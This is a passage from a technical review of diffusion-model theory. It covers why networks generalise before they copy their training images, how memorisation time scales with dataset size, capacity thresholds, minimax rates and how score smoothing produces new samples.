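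The network with 4 million parameters reached its best FID after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images, n. It started producing copies of them after about 300n steps, and the share of copies then rose. The network can therefore generate good new faces before it starts copying only if 300n is more than 100,000, which takes about 330 images. Copying starts at about 307,000 steps with 1,024 images and at about 9.8 million with 32,768. In one run with 1,024 images, none of the samples were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47% were after 1.62 million.

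At low noise, the training and test losses also separated after a training time proportional to n. This happened before any copies appeared, because a network has to fit the empirical score fairly closely before it reproduces training images. With 32,768 images, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps, so the 9.8 million figure is largely extrapolated from smaller sets.

Doubling the number of channels halved the time to reach each point, so the smallest training set with a window stayed about the same across the three network sizes. Bonnaire and colleagues found the same two phases in a small network trained on eight-dimensional data from two Gaussians, where they could measure the distance to the true distribution directly. The phases also appeared with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, but after far fewer steps.

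### Why repetition does not explain the delay

A network might copy an image once it has seen it often enough. At a fixed batch size, this would also make the memorisation time proportional to n. With 512 images per batch, 300n steps use each training image about 154,000 times, whatever the value of n.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks on 128 to 512 images with the whole training set in every batch, so each step used every image exactly once. The memorisation time still grew in proportion to the number of training images, n. If repetition determined the memorisation time, all the networks should have started copying after the same number of steps.

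Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, attribute the delay to the small weight of each image in the loss. The loss is an average over the n training images, so an error that affects only one image is weighted by 1/n, and gradient descent takes about n times as long to correct it as an error common to all images, which counts in full. Smaller batches do not change this on average, because each image appears in a fraction B/n of batches of size B and makes up 1/B of each, so its average weight is still 1/n.

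Favero and colleagues made this argument precise for kernel regression, a simplified form of learning in which a fixed function of two inputs determines how much a correction at one changes the output at the other. At noise level σ, learning the pull towards individual training images takes a time of at least the order of

n/σ^ν,

where ν depends on how smooth the kernel is at short distances. It is 1 for very wide ReLU networks whose parameters barely move during training, and 2 for the random-features model described below. Halving the noise therefore doubles the minimum time in the first case and quadruples it in the second. Networks with one hidden layer followed this scaling in simulations, even when their parameters moved enough for the kernel to change.

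### Smooth functions before sharp ones

The 1/n weight is one reason for the delay. Another is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

Suppose the n training points are drawn from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. The best denoiser for the true distribution is the straight line y/(1 + σ²). When the noise is much smaller than the gaps between the points, the empirical denoiser is a staircase that is flat near each training point and jumps halfway between neighbours. If two neighbours are a distance g apart, the jump between them is about σ²/g wide, so it gets steeper as the noise falls. Over distances much larger than the gaps, the staircase follows the straight line, and the difference between them is a sawtooth whose shape depends on where the training points lie.

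A network with spectral bias learns the line early and the sawtooth late. If training stops in between, the network is close to the best denoiser for the true distribution, although its training loss could still fall. Bonnaire and colleagues consider spectral bias the likely cause of the delay in U-Nets, but they could calculate the training dynamics only for a much simpler network.

### The random-features model

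The simpler network has two layers. A matrix R of random weights turns the d input values into p features, and training adjusts only the matrix A that combines these features into an output:

s(x) = A φ(Rx/√d)/√p.

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each feature, and s(x) is the network's estimate of the score. The training data are Gaussian, and d, p and n all go to infinity while their ratios stay fixed.

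Since the output is linear in A, the equation for gradient descent is linear too, and it can be solved exactly. The solution splits into p independent directions, the eigenvectors of a matrix U that records how strongly pairs of features vary together over the noisy training data. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, the remaining distance to the optimum shrinks exponentially, over a time proportional to

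p/(dΔλ),

where Δ is the variance of the added noise. Large eigenvalues therefore mean fast learning.

When p is much larger than n and n is much larger than d, the directions fall into these groups:

- d directions have eigenvalues of order p/d. Their learning time does not depend on n. While the network learns them, the training and test losses fall together.
- n directions have eigenvalues of order p/n. Inserting this into the formula gives a learning time proportional to n/(dΔ). While the network learns them, the training loss falls and the test loss rises.
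- The other p - n - d directions affect neither loss.

With d = 100, p = 6,400 and n = 1,600, for example, there are 100 fast directions, 1,600 slow ones and 4,700 that have no effect. Doubling the training set doubles the time needed for the slow directions but doesn't change the time needed for the fast ones. This gives the two timescales seen in the U-Nets.

More data also improve what the network learns in the fast phase. In simulations, the squared error of the score settled at a level roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many images halved it. However, because the score of a Gaussian is linear, the model cannot explain how a network learns the shapes of faces before copying begins, only why copying takes so long.

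### The role of repeated noise

In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) extended the calculation to a broader class of networks. They traced the slow directions to the fact that diffusion training shows the network the same image under many different noise patterns, whereas ordinary regression pairs each training input with one noisy target. They therefore considered a training set in which each image appears with m fixed noise patterns.

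With one noise pattern per image (m = 1), all the eigenvalues are large and relate to the overall shape of the distribution. When m is above 1, a second group of much smaller eigenvalues appears, whose eigenvectors follow the noise patterns of individual images. The large eigenvalues are of order nm/d and the small ones of order m. The learning time for an eigenvalue λ is about nm/(dλ), which gives a constant for the first group and n/d for the second. The memorisation time therefore does not depend on m, as long as m is above 1. This agrees with the full-batch experiment, in which more repetition did not make copying happen earlier.

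Urfin and colleagues also intervened on the small eigenvalues directly. In the simplified networks, they kept only the largest eigenvalues, and the number they kept determined whether the model generalised or memorised. In U-Nets, a penalty aimed at the slow group suppressed memorisation. These experiments are stronger evidence for the mechanism than the match between the two timescales alone, because other mechanisms could also produce that match.

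### Larger networks, other data and text

Favero and colleagues found a memorisation time proportional to n in much larger networks. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. After 262,144 steps, all the samples were copies of training images for the smaller sets, and 1% were copies for the largest. Stopping the run with 16,384 images at its memorisation time gave an FID of 5.4 and no copies. Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on 8,192 images, followed the same pattern.

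A text model with 165 million parameters, which learned to fill in hidden characters in 64 to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, also began copying its training data later when it had more passages. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports that the memorisation time grows as the number of training examples, n, to a power between about 1.0 and 1.1, both for diffusion transformers and for GPT models, which generate one symbol at a time. With a power of 1.1, a hundred times as much data would make copying start 158 times later. The delay therefore does not depend on images, convolution or diffusion.

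### Large learning rates

The learning rate limits which minima of the loss the optimiser can settle in. Suppose the loss near a minimum is aθ²/2, where θ is a single parameter and a is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 - ηa. This brings θ closer to the minimum only if a is below 2/η. If a is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 20.

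In *Taking a Big Step*, Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) applied this limit to the empirical score, using two-layer ReLU networks on one-dimensional data. To come close to the empirical score at a low noise level σ, such a network needs a slope that changes sharply between training points, which puts it in a steeply curved minimum. They proved that if σ is small enough and the learning rate η exceeds a constant times σ², SGD cannot settle arbitrarily close to the empirical score.

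In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. With a learning rate of 0.05, the generated points lay close to the training points. With a learning rate of 2, they resembled samples from a Gaussian fitted to the training data, and were closer to the true distribution because it was also a Gaussian. On photographs, a Gaussian fit would only give blurred images. Wu and colleagues note that their theorem does not guarantee better samples.

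A large learning rate also cannot be the main reason for the delay in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, because they kept the learning rate fixed at 0.01 and their networks eventually copied anyway. The theorem rules out an arbitrarily close fit to the empirical score, but a network can start copying with a looser fit.

### Which settings improve samples before copying begins

Marion and Wu varied four settings one at a time in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They defined the memorisation time as the point in training when the test loss separates from the training loss. They measured fidelity by the smallest sliced Wasserstein distance that a network reached before then.

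| Setting increased | Range | Steps until memorisation | Best fidelity before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | More, in proportion | Better |
| Parameters | 3 to 201 million | Fewer | Better |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 | Fewer, in proportion | Worse |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | Fewer, but less than in proportion | Better |

Larger networks therefore memorised sooner, but they generated a better distribution before they did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that generalisation depends only on the ratio of parameters to data, since a larger network and a smaller training set both raise that ratio but have opposite effects on fidelity.

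The benefits of small batches and large learning rates resemble those predicted by the theory of stable minima, in which both lead SGD towards flatter minima. But that theory describes where training ends, and Marion and Wu saw the benefits long before then. They propose developing a theory of the optimiser's path, which could describe the network at any step.

Their batch-size result also conflicts with the earlier experiments. If the number of steps until memorisation is proportional to n and inversely proportional to the batch size, copying starts after a fixed number of passes through the training set, as the repetition explanation predicts. Bonnaire and colleagues' full-batch networks should then all have started copying at the same step, but they did not. Favero and colleagues also found almost the same memorisation time with small and full batches.

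Marion and Wu used Adam, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues trained their face models with SGD. The choice of optimiser alone probably does not explain the conflict, because Bonnaire and colleagues also found a memorisation time proportional to n when they used Adam with full batches on the data from two Gaussians. The conflict affects how to decide when to stop training, since one result implies counting steps and the other implies counting passes through the data.

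### Bounds that depend on the optimiser

Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models*, prove limits on overfitting that take the training procedure into account. They replace one training image with a fresh one, train again, and ask how much the learned score changes on noisy versions of the fresh image. If the average squared change is ε², the square roots of the expected training and test losses differ by at most ε. A network that depends little on any single image therefore has a small gap between the two losses.

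For SGD with a learning rate that falls in proportion to 1/k at step k, together with two common measures that keep the parameters and the updates small, they show that ε² is at most of the order of

K^a/n

after K steps, where a is between 0 and 1 and depends on the learning rate and the smoothness of the network. If a is 0.5, four times as many steps double the bound, and doubling the training set halves it. The bound allows the number of steps to grow faster than n, but this does not contradict the linear law. With a learning rate that falls so quickly, later steps barely change the network, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues kept theirs fixed.

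Farghly and colleagues also considered the randomness that fresh noise patterns add to the gradient. By approximating it as Gaussian, they obtained a bound that stops growing with the number of steps. Two training runs on slightly different datasets drift apart, but the shared randomness makes it possible to pair them so that they move closer again on average. However, the bound can level off at an extremely high value, so networks can still memorise after long training.

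A small gap does not imply good samples. Farghly and colleagues point out that an algorithm has no gap if it chooses its score at random, without using the data.

### Is the absence of copying explained?

Marion and Wu argue that researchers have largely explained why large diffusion models do not memorise their training data. The memorisation time grows in proportion to the size of the training set, and for large sets it exceeds any practical amount of training. The constant from the face experiments is 300 steps per image, so memorising a billion images would take 300 billion steps. The constant depends on the network and the optimiser, but it would have to be many orders of magnitude smaller to change the conclusion.

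The evidence supports this for images that occur once in a large training set. An image that appears k times among n, however, has weight k/n in the loss, so by Favero and colleagues' argument the network should memorise it about k times sooner. In Bonnaire and colleagues' largest set, a face repeated 100 times would be at risk of being memorised after about 98,000 steps, roughly when the model first produces good samples. This would help explain why commercial models occasionally produce near-copies of training images.

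A network's architecture and the number of training images can also prevent copying. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet could not represent the empirical score of whole images, however long it trained, because its receptive field was small. Bonnaire and colleagues expect that, above some number of images, a network of a given size can never memorise them. Early stopping matters for networks that could learn the empirical score with longer training, such as the large U-Nets of Favero and colleagues.

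Samples can also depend on the training set without copying it. Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces and found that the networks generated nearly identical images from the same noise until the memorisation time. Garnier-Brun and colleagues used 1,024 faces per network and found that the two networks' images diverged well before the test loss reached its minimum. Urfin and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping may not be enough. Marion and Wu's conclusion therefore holds for exact copying in large datasets, but not for weaker forms of dependence on the training data.

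### What networks learn before they copy

Marion and Wu think the more important open question is what a network learns before the memorisation time. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) partly answer this for the start of training in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*. They trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and tested it on real images and on samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 steps, it denoised both equally well, so it was using nothing beyond correlations between pairs of pixels. After that, it denoised the real images better, which contain structure that the Gaussian lacks. They found the same result with images of faces.

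Bardone and colleagues explain the order with a simple model in which the data look like Gaussian noise except along two directions. The data have a larger variance along the first direction, so it can be detected from the covariance. The second direction has the same variance as the remaining ones, but the distribution along it is not Gaussian, which can be detected only from fourth-order statistics. The denoiser has to find both directions by adjusting a single vector, using a new data point at each step.

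A random starting vector has an overlap of about 1/√d with any given direction. If a direction first shows up in statistics of order k, the push towards it is proportional to the overlap to the power k - 1. For d = 1,024, the overlap is about 1/32, so the push is proportional to 1/32 for the covariance and 1/32,768 for fourth-order statistics. Up to constants and logarithms, the denoiser needs d^(k-1) data points to learn the direction, or about a thousand for the covariance and a billion for the fourth-order structure.

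The fourth-order structure becomes much easier to learn if it is correlated with the structure in the covariance. Bardone and colleagues prove that the number of data points needed then grows only in proportion to d. Photographs are probably closer to this case, since the U-Net started using higher-order structure after only about 1,000 steps. Its convolutions may also have helped by reducing the number of pixels it had to process together.

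Stopping before a network starts copying does not ensure fidelity, as Favero and colleagues' experiments with an artificial grammar show. Their grammar had five levels, 16 symbols per level and three rules per symbol. According to a formula from their earlier work, a network needs about 430 training strings to learn the rules up to the second level, 1,300 up to the third and 11,700 for the whole grammar. With 1,024 strings, the network learned the two lowest levels before the memorisation time. The strings it generated satisfied the rules of the two highest levels only once it was copying, so no stopping time would have given strings that were both new and fully grammatical.

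Networks trained on 4,096 and 16,384 strings from a three-level grammar, which takes about 4,100 strings to learn, did reach such a phase, with errors in fewer than 15% of the strings they generated. The number of steps they needed to learn the rules depended on the grammar rather than on the size of the training set. A larger training set therefore gives the network both enough examples to determine the deeper rules and more time to learn them.

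Photographs have no known grammar, so nobody can calculate the corresponding thresholds for them. Marion and Wu suggest looking at the geometry of the images instead. They cite proofs that, when data lie on a low-dimensional surface, learning where the surface lies takes fewer samples than learning how the data are distributed along it. A network could then generate plausible new images while getting the frequencies of different kinds of image wrong.

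## Network size, simplicity and statistical guarantees

Marion and Wu's larger networks memorised the training data sooner, but before that they learned a better distribution. Classical learning theory would not predict this, because it ties generalisation to capacity, roughly how many different functions a model can represent. Capacity limits what a diffusion model can copy, but we can infer little from it about which new images the model will generate.

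### Random labels and the simplicity prior

Classical theory bounds the gap between training and test error by the capacity of the whole class of functions. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images random labels and found that networks did not take much longer to memorise these than to fit the true labels. No network can predict random labels on new images better than chance. A bound that depends only on the class of functions and the number of examples must be at least as large as the gap for random labels, so it cannot explain why the same networks do well on the true labels.

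Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, reply that capacity measures count all functions equally, although some are much easier to reach than others. They repeatedly drew the parameters of a small network at random and recorded which function each draw produced. The network had seven binary inputs and one binary output, so there were 2^128 possible functions, almost all of which it could represent. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-39, and a sample of ten billion should contain no repeats.

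In fact, some functions occurred very often. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

1/(r ln 2^128),

which gives about 1.1% for the most common one. Extrapolated to all the functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could describe them briefly. A theorem from algorithmic information theory predicts this pattern for any map that is itself simple. It doesn't prove that such a map favours some outputs, but if it does, the likely outputs must have short descriptions.

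Valle Pérez and colleagues turn this prior into a guarantee with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average test error of a randomly chosen function. Let P(U) be the probability that random parameters reproduce all n training labels. For an algorithm that picks among such functions in proportion to their prior probability, the expected test error is, for large n, at most about

1 - P(U)^(1/n).

With two classes, a typical random labelling has a P(U) of at most about 2^(-n), so the error bound is no better than chance, or 50%. If the true labels follow a simpler rule and P(U) is 2^(-n/10), the error bound for the same network is 6.7%.

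The argument assumes that SGD samples almost uniformly from the parameters that fit the data. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein tested this in 2024 by comparing trained networks with random ones that also fitted a small training set. Wider networks generalised better only when SGD had trained them, so the optimiser improves generalisation in a way that the prior does not. Greg Yang and Hadi Salman showed in 2019 that the simplicity prior can also disappear in deep networks with large random weights when a smooth, saturating function replaces the ReLU.

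Researchers have hardly extended this argument to generative models. PAC-Bayes bounds exist for GANs and VAEs, but they do not rest on a preference for simple functions. Diffusion models pose a more basic obstacle, because the argument needs many functions that fit the data perfectly, so that the prior can favour the simpler ones, and the denoising loss has only one minimiser. A simplicity prior could still affect which functions a network learns before it reaches that minimiser. In the closest experiments, Floros and colleagues averaged over the outputs of untrained denoisers to predict what an architecture learns best, but did not measure how complex the resulting functions were.

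### When a network is too small to copy

A training set of n images with d values each contains nd numbers. Above some n, a network of fixed size can no longer represent the empirical score, however long it trains. *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, by George, Veiga and Macris (2025), locates this threshold in a random-features model, in which training adjusts only the weights on p fixed features. Bonnaire and colleagues later used the same model to study training time. George and colleagues calculated the errors at the minimum of the loss, which includes a small penalty on large weights, for Gaussian data and large n, p and d.

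With unlimited noise patterns per image, the model generalises when p is well below n and memorises when p is well above it. The test error rises sharply around p = n, which a rough count explains. At low noise, the empirical score pulls towards a different image near each of the n training points, which sets about n conditions for each output pixel. The model has p adjustable weights per output pixel to meet them. Its dp trained weights therefore equal the number of values in the training set when p = n.

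When each image appears with only one fixed noise pattern, the test error instead peaks at p = n and falls again for larger networks, as in ordinary regression. At low noise, the error is at least a hundred times smaller than with unlimited noise patterns, and George and colleagues see no memorisation. More noise patterns per image improve generalisation in small networks but strengthen memorisation in large ones. In practice, every pass through the data adds new patterns.

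Simulations agreed with the threshold, but they began generation from slightly noisy training images, so they tested whether a sample near a training image stays there, not whether a sample that starts from pure noise ends up there. U-Nets trained on handwritten digits and clothing images also copied more when they were larger relative to the training set, which supports the trend but not the exact position of the threshold.

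A network too small to store every training image could still store some of them. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, ask when storing images gives a lower training loss than learning the true distribution. Their data come from K well-separated Gaussian clusters with variance v in every variable. The model is the exact denoiser for a mixture of M Gaussians with learned centres and a learned shared variance. It can represent the true distribution when M = K, and it can put a centre on every training image when M = n, the number of training images.

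They compare two denoisers, measuring how far each one's training loss exceeds the minimum. The true denoiser has an excess of about

d v σ²/(v + σ²)

because it treats every training image as an ordinary draw from its cluster. A denoiser that stores M of the n images has an excess of about

C(1 - M/n) d v,

where C is between 1 and 2. It makes almost no excess error on the stored images but a large one on the rest, because it replaces each of them with a stored image. For v = 1, σ = 0.5 and C = 2, the two are equal when M is 90% of n. A model with fewer components has a lower training loss if it generalises, and a model with more has a lower loss if it copies.

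The crossover grows in proportion to n, as the experiments confirmed. Most samples from trained models were copies once M reached about 80% of n. Buchanan and colleagues weighted the noise levels to match observed transitions, so the 80% figure is partly fitted. They could then predict the transition to within one or two components, even in settings held out from the fit. A similar transition appeared with clothing shapes in random colours. In both cases the model had the same mathematical form as the data, which is not true of any network trained on photographs.

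Since each centre has d values, this threshold is also reached when the number of parameters is close to the number of values in the training set. The same count gives a plausible threshold for the U-Net of Kadkhodaie and colleagues. The network has 7.6 million parameters, which is about the number of pixels in 1,200 of their face images, and it stopped copying its training images when the training set size was somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000. The agreement may be partly luck, because neighbouring pixels are similar and an image can therefore be stored in far fewer numbers than it has pixels.

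Capacity clearly matters for the largest datasets. The denoisers of the first Stable Diffusion models had fewer than a billion parameters and were trained on about two billion images, so they could have stored only a small part of the training set. But limited capacity cannot explain why the U-Nets of Favero and colleagues generalised before they copied training images, because these networks had ten times as many parameters as the largest CIFAR-10 subset had values.

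### What minimax theorems prove

Another line of theory concerns how close a diffusion model can get to the true distribution. An estimator is minimax optimal if no other has a smaller worst-case error over a class of densities, up to a constant factor. Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023) proved in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* that diffusion models are nearly minimax optimal for densities of smoothness s on a d-dimensional cube. The result requires the density to stay above a positive constant throughout the cube and to be very smooth near the cube's boundary. Away from the boundary, the definition of smoothness allows some discontinuous densities.

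They measure the error in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order of

n^(-s/(2s+d)),

which is the classical rate for the unsquared error. They also prove that no estimator can do better in the worst case.

The proof balances two errors. A ReLU network with N non-zero weights can approximate the population score with a squared error of order N^(-2s/d). Adding weights reduces this error, but fitting N weights to n images adds another of order N/n. The total is smallest when N is of order n^(d/(2s+d)), and the square root of that minimum gives the rate above.

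The rate is better for the Wasserstein distance, close to n^(-(s+1)/(2s+d)). An error made late in generation can move probability mass only a short distance, so the score can be less accurate at low noise. Oko and colleagues use this by training separate networks for different ranges of noise. If the data lie on a flat subspace with d' dimensions, d' replaces d in this rate.

Later work relaxed several of these conditions. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe results that do not require the density to stay above a positive constant, although these use a kernel estimator of the score instead of a neural network. Other results extend the optimal rates to samplers that add no randomness during generation. In 2024, Rong Tang and Yun Yang extended the theory from flat subspaces to curved surfaces. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) considers the easier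 task of finding the surface without learning how the data are distributed along it. A coarse estimate of the score at low noise is enough to project points onto the surface at a nearly optimal rate.

### Why a trained network need not follow the theorem

The theorem of Oko and colleagues concerns the network with the lowest training loss in a restricted class. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and s = 2, the formula for N gives about 49,000 non-zero weights, slightly less than one per image. A network of that size could not store the training set, so finding the exact minimum would be safe. However, the theorem also allows the number of weights to be larger by a factor of (log N)^8, which is more than 100 million here. It therefore describes what happens as n goes to infinity and does not determine how large a network should be for a real dataset.

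Practical networks are much less restricted than those in the theorem. Marion and Wu argue that convergence theorems are unlikely to explain their success, partly because standard networks can memorise their training data. The theorem's limit on network size prevents memorisation, whereas in practice training stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

Convergence alone does not rule out copying. The training set approaches the true distribution in Wasserstein distance at a rate of order n^(-1/d), so a model that reproduces it does too. Only a faster rate shows that a model does more than copy. At s = 2 and d = 3,072, the optimal exponent is 3/3,076, compared with 1/3,072 for copying, and both rates are far too slow to matter at any realistic n.

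Even if we assume that images have few intrinsic dimensions, the theoretical convergence rate is slow. Goyal and Póczos (2026), in *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, take 19 dimensions, a low estimate for ImageNet. With s = 2, the error in total variation falls like n^(-2/23), so reducing it tenfold takes more than 10^11 times as much data. Published scaling experiments suggest that FID falls roughly like n^(-0.54) when training is tuned well. The gap between the two exponents is very large, though they are not strictly comparable because FID is not total variation.

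Goyal and Póczos suspect that smoothness is too weak a description of real data. A worst-case theorem must hold for every smooth density, including ones that differ only by small, intricate ripples. They instead assume that the true distribution is drawn from a prior concentrated on relatively few possibilities, and they define a number k that measures this concentration. With n samples, the best average error is then of order √(k/n) up to logarithmic factors, so four times as much data roughly halves it. This bound assumes that the learner knows the prior, so it shows how much a well-matched inductive bias could achieve, but not that neural networks have one.

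They also observe that GANs and diffusion models have both been proved minimax optimal, although diffusion models often do better in practice. They conjecture that the difference comes from optimisation, which the theorems assume to be perfect. A few results address the optimiser. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, gradient descent on the diffusion objective provably learns a mixture of two spherical Gaussians from a random start. For more than two, the proof requires well-separated clusters and a starting point close to the solution.

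Cui and colleagues point out that bounds on the convergence rate also give little information about the shape of the learned distribution and leave out architectures that cannot represent the true one. They study a solvable two-layer network, including cases where it cannot represent the true distribution, and find that its samples can be less varied than the data. Training the network repeatedly on its own output can reduce this variety further.

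### Limits on information instead of parameters

Hunt and colleagues give an information-theoretic account that does not count parameters. Their Bayesian models are empirical denoisers in which each output pixel is computed from only part of the noisy image. In Kamb and Ganguli's local machine, that part is the patch around the pixel, but Hunt and colleagues' theory covers any such restriction.

Their criterion for copying whole images, mutual information above log n, then applies to each pixel separately. If I is the information that a pixel's view carries about the clean image, the entropy, or remaining uncertainty about which training image is underneath, is

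log n - I

as long as I is below log n, and zero otherwise. While the entropy is positive, the pixel averages over several training images, and at zero it copies from one.

This predicts how large a patch can be at each noise level before the model copies. For grey images with independent Gaussian pixels of variance 1, each pixel carries ½ log(1 + 1/σ²) of information. With 50,000 training images, the critical patch is then about 14 pixels wide at σ = 3, 6 at σ = 1 and 3 at σ = 0.3. Correlated pixels carry less information in total, so real images allow larger patches. More data help only slowly, because at high noise the critical width grows in proportion to

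σ √(log n),

and a hundred times as many images widen the patch by only 19%.

The critical patch is also close to the best size for denoising new images. In one example at σ = 1, a patch 7 pixels wide worked best. With 5 pixels the model missed useful context, and with 15 it restored a training image perfectly but did badly on a new one. This could explain why the windows Kamb and Ganguli measured shrink as the noise falls, a question they left open. If a network uses as much context as it can without identifying individual training images, its windows should shrink as the noise falls.

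The Wiener filter gives a different reason for windows to shrink, because the range of useful correlations also falls with the noise. Hunt and colleagues show that the two widths nearly coincide for photographs. In images whose statistics look the same at every magnification, both widths grow in proportion to σ, so larger images need no additional data to avoid copying. Real photographs deviate slightly from this, so log n has to grow like the image width to the power ε, with ε between about 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose 50,000 images are just enough at a width of 32 pixels. With ε = 0.2, a width of 320 pixels would need about 28 million, far fewer than if the requirement grew exponentially with the number of pixels. This amount of data lets each pixel use the context that a linear denoiser needs, but it does not guarantee that distant parts of an image fit together.

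Hunt and colleagues tested the entropy formula with patches of 5 by 5 pixels. On two kinds of synthetic data, the measured entropy followed the calculated information and then levelled off at the predicted point. For CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces, nobody can calculate the information exactly, so they used an upper limit, the value for Gaussian data with the same covariance. The measurements stayed below this limit, as expected, but this is a weaker test. All these tests concern the Bayesian models themselves, not trained networks.

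Trained U-Nets with attention and diffusion transformers were compared with the patch-based model on individual images generated from the same noise. They matched it best after 10 to 30 passes through the data, with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93 on four datasets. Two networks trained on separate halves of the data also agreed with each other at that stage. The match with the patch-based model then slowly declined as training continued.

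The theory therefore describes an early stage of training better than the finished network. The early match may come partly from correlations between pairs of pixels, which were all that Bardone and colleagues' U-Net used at first. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their models cannot capture a bias towards linear functions, or other effects of architecture and training. They also do not relate a network's size to the information each output pixel uses, so the parameter thresholds and the information threshold remain separate results.

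## How a smoothed score produces new samples

Most errors in approximating the empirical score only make a network's samples worse, but smoothing the score can be useful. If the learned score changes gradually where the empirical score changes steeply, samples can end up between training points. Spectral bias is one reason to expect networks to smooth the score in this way.

### A ramp instead of a step

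The two training points at -1 and +1 show how this works. At low noise, their empirical denoiser tanh(y/σ²) is almost a step, which returns -1 for nearly every negative y and +1 for nearly every positive one. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, replaces the step with a ramp,

D(y) = y/(1 - κσ),

which levels off when it reaches -1 or +1. A smaller κ makes the ramp gentler, and κσ has to be below 1.

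On the ramp, a sample moves towards the nearer training point too slowly to reach it before the noise level falls to zero. If the sampler adds no randomness, a sample at y ends at y/(1 - κσ). With κ = 1 and σ = 0.3, a sample at 0.2 ends at 0.29, whereas the empirical denoiser would take it to +1. Samples beyond the ends of the ramp still end on a training point.

Suppose the ramp replaces the step at noise level σ, when the samples still have the same distribution as noisy training points. With κ = 1, about 16% of the samples end between the two training points, and they fill the gap more evenly when σ is larger. For σ = 0.5, the density halfway between the points is 44% of the density just inside the points, but for σ = 0.3 it is about 1%.

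Chen also explains why a network might learn a ramp. At low noise, almost all noisy training points lie within a few σ of -1 or +1, so the loss hardly depends on the denoiser's output in the middle. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, biases a two-layer ReLU network toward functions whose slope changes little in total. Chen proves that, at low noise, the ramp's total change in slope is less than twice the minimum among functions with similarly small error. But the proof covers only values of κ above about 1.9, for which fewer than 3% of samples land between the points. In Chen's experiments, a stronger penalty produced a gentler ramp.

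If the two points lie in a space with more dimensions, the empirical score also pulls samples onto the line through them. Smoothing does not change this pull because it is linear in the distance from the line. The samples therefore still end up on the line, but spread out along it. Stopping generation early with the exact score would instead leave noise in every direction.

Chen found similar behaviour in networks trained without weight decay on points around a circle. The networks' samples lay along nearly straight segments between neighbouring training points, forming a polygon. The middle of each side of such a polygon lies inside the circle by about 8% of the radius with eight points and about 2% with 16. Networks also filled gaps between training points on curved two-dimensional surfaces in up to 20 dimensions.

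### Averages of training images

*Closed-Form Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon, 2023) smooths the empirical score without a network. The method makes M slightly perturbed copies of the noisy image, applies the empirical denoiser to each, and averages the results. At low noise, the denoiser returns the nearest training image for each copy, so the result is an average of M training images, possibly with repeats. The paper proves that the final samples are also such averages if the sampling steps are small enough. For the training points -1 and +1 and M = 4, the only possible samples are -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

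Moderate smoothing can bring samples closer to the true distribution. Scarvelis and colleagues built a model from 500 points on a two-dimensional checkerboard and compared its samples with 5,000 points from the same checkerboard. As they increased the smoothing, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets first fell, then rose quickly as samples filled the white squares too.

Scarvelis and colleagues also generated pictures of butterflies at 128 by 128 pixels. These had a Kernel Inception Distance (KID, a relative of FID for which lower is better) of 0.011, compared with 0.022 for a diffusion model trained for about five hours. But their details were softer, and the method worked partly because the butterflies in the dataset are well aligned. Averaging unaligned photographs produces a blur, so for faces they averaged compressed codes instead of pixels. This gave a KID of 0.092, compared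 with 0.108 for a VAE. They consider averaging unsuitable on its own for most photographs.

Smoothing can thus produce new samples, but they are faithful to p only if p has mass between the training points. For example, the samples that Aithal and colleagues found in the gaps between Gaussians came from a smoothed score, and they were errors because p has little mass there.

### Smoothing the log-density

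A kernel density estimator smooths the density, while a diffusion model with a smoothed score smooths the logarithm of the density. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why this difference matters when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. Suppose that half the neighbourhood of a point has a density of 1 and the other half a density of 10^-12. Averaging the densities gives about 0.5, but averaging their logarithms gives a density of 10^-6. Smoothing the logarithm therefore spreads much less probability into the nearly empty region than smoothing the density does.

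If the training points lie on a flat surface, the log-density separates exactly into a part that depends on position along the surface and a part that depends on distance from it. The squared distance from a point y to a training point is the squared distance along the surface plus r², where r is the distance from y to the surface. Because r² is the same for every training point, the log-density at noise level σ is a function of position along the surface minus r²/(2σ²). Smoothing r² only adds a constant, which disappears when the density is normalised, so smoothing the log-density moves probability along the surface but not away from it. By contrast, smoothing the density itself with a Gaussian of variance h² adds h² to the variance in every direction.

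For a curved surface, this holds only approximately. Farghly and colleagues bound the difference between smoothing equally in all directions and smoothing only along the surface. With enough data, and up to logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to

K(k + 1)/τ.

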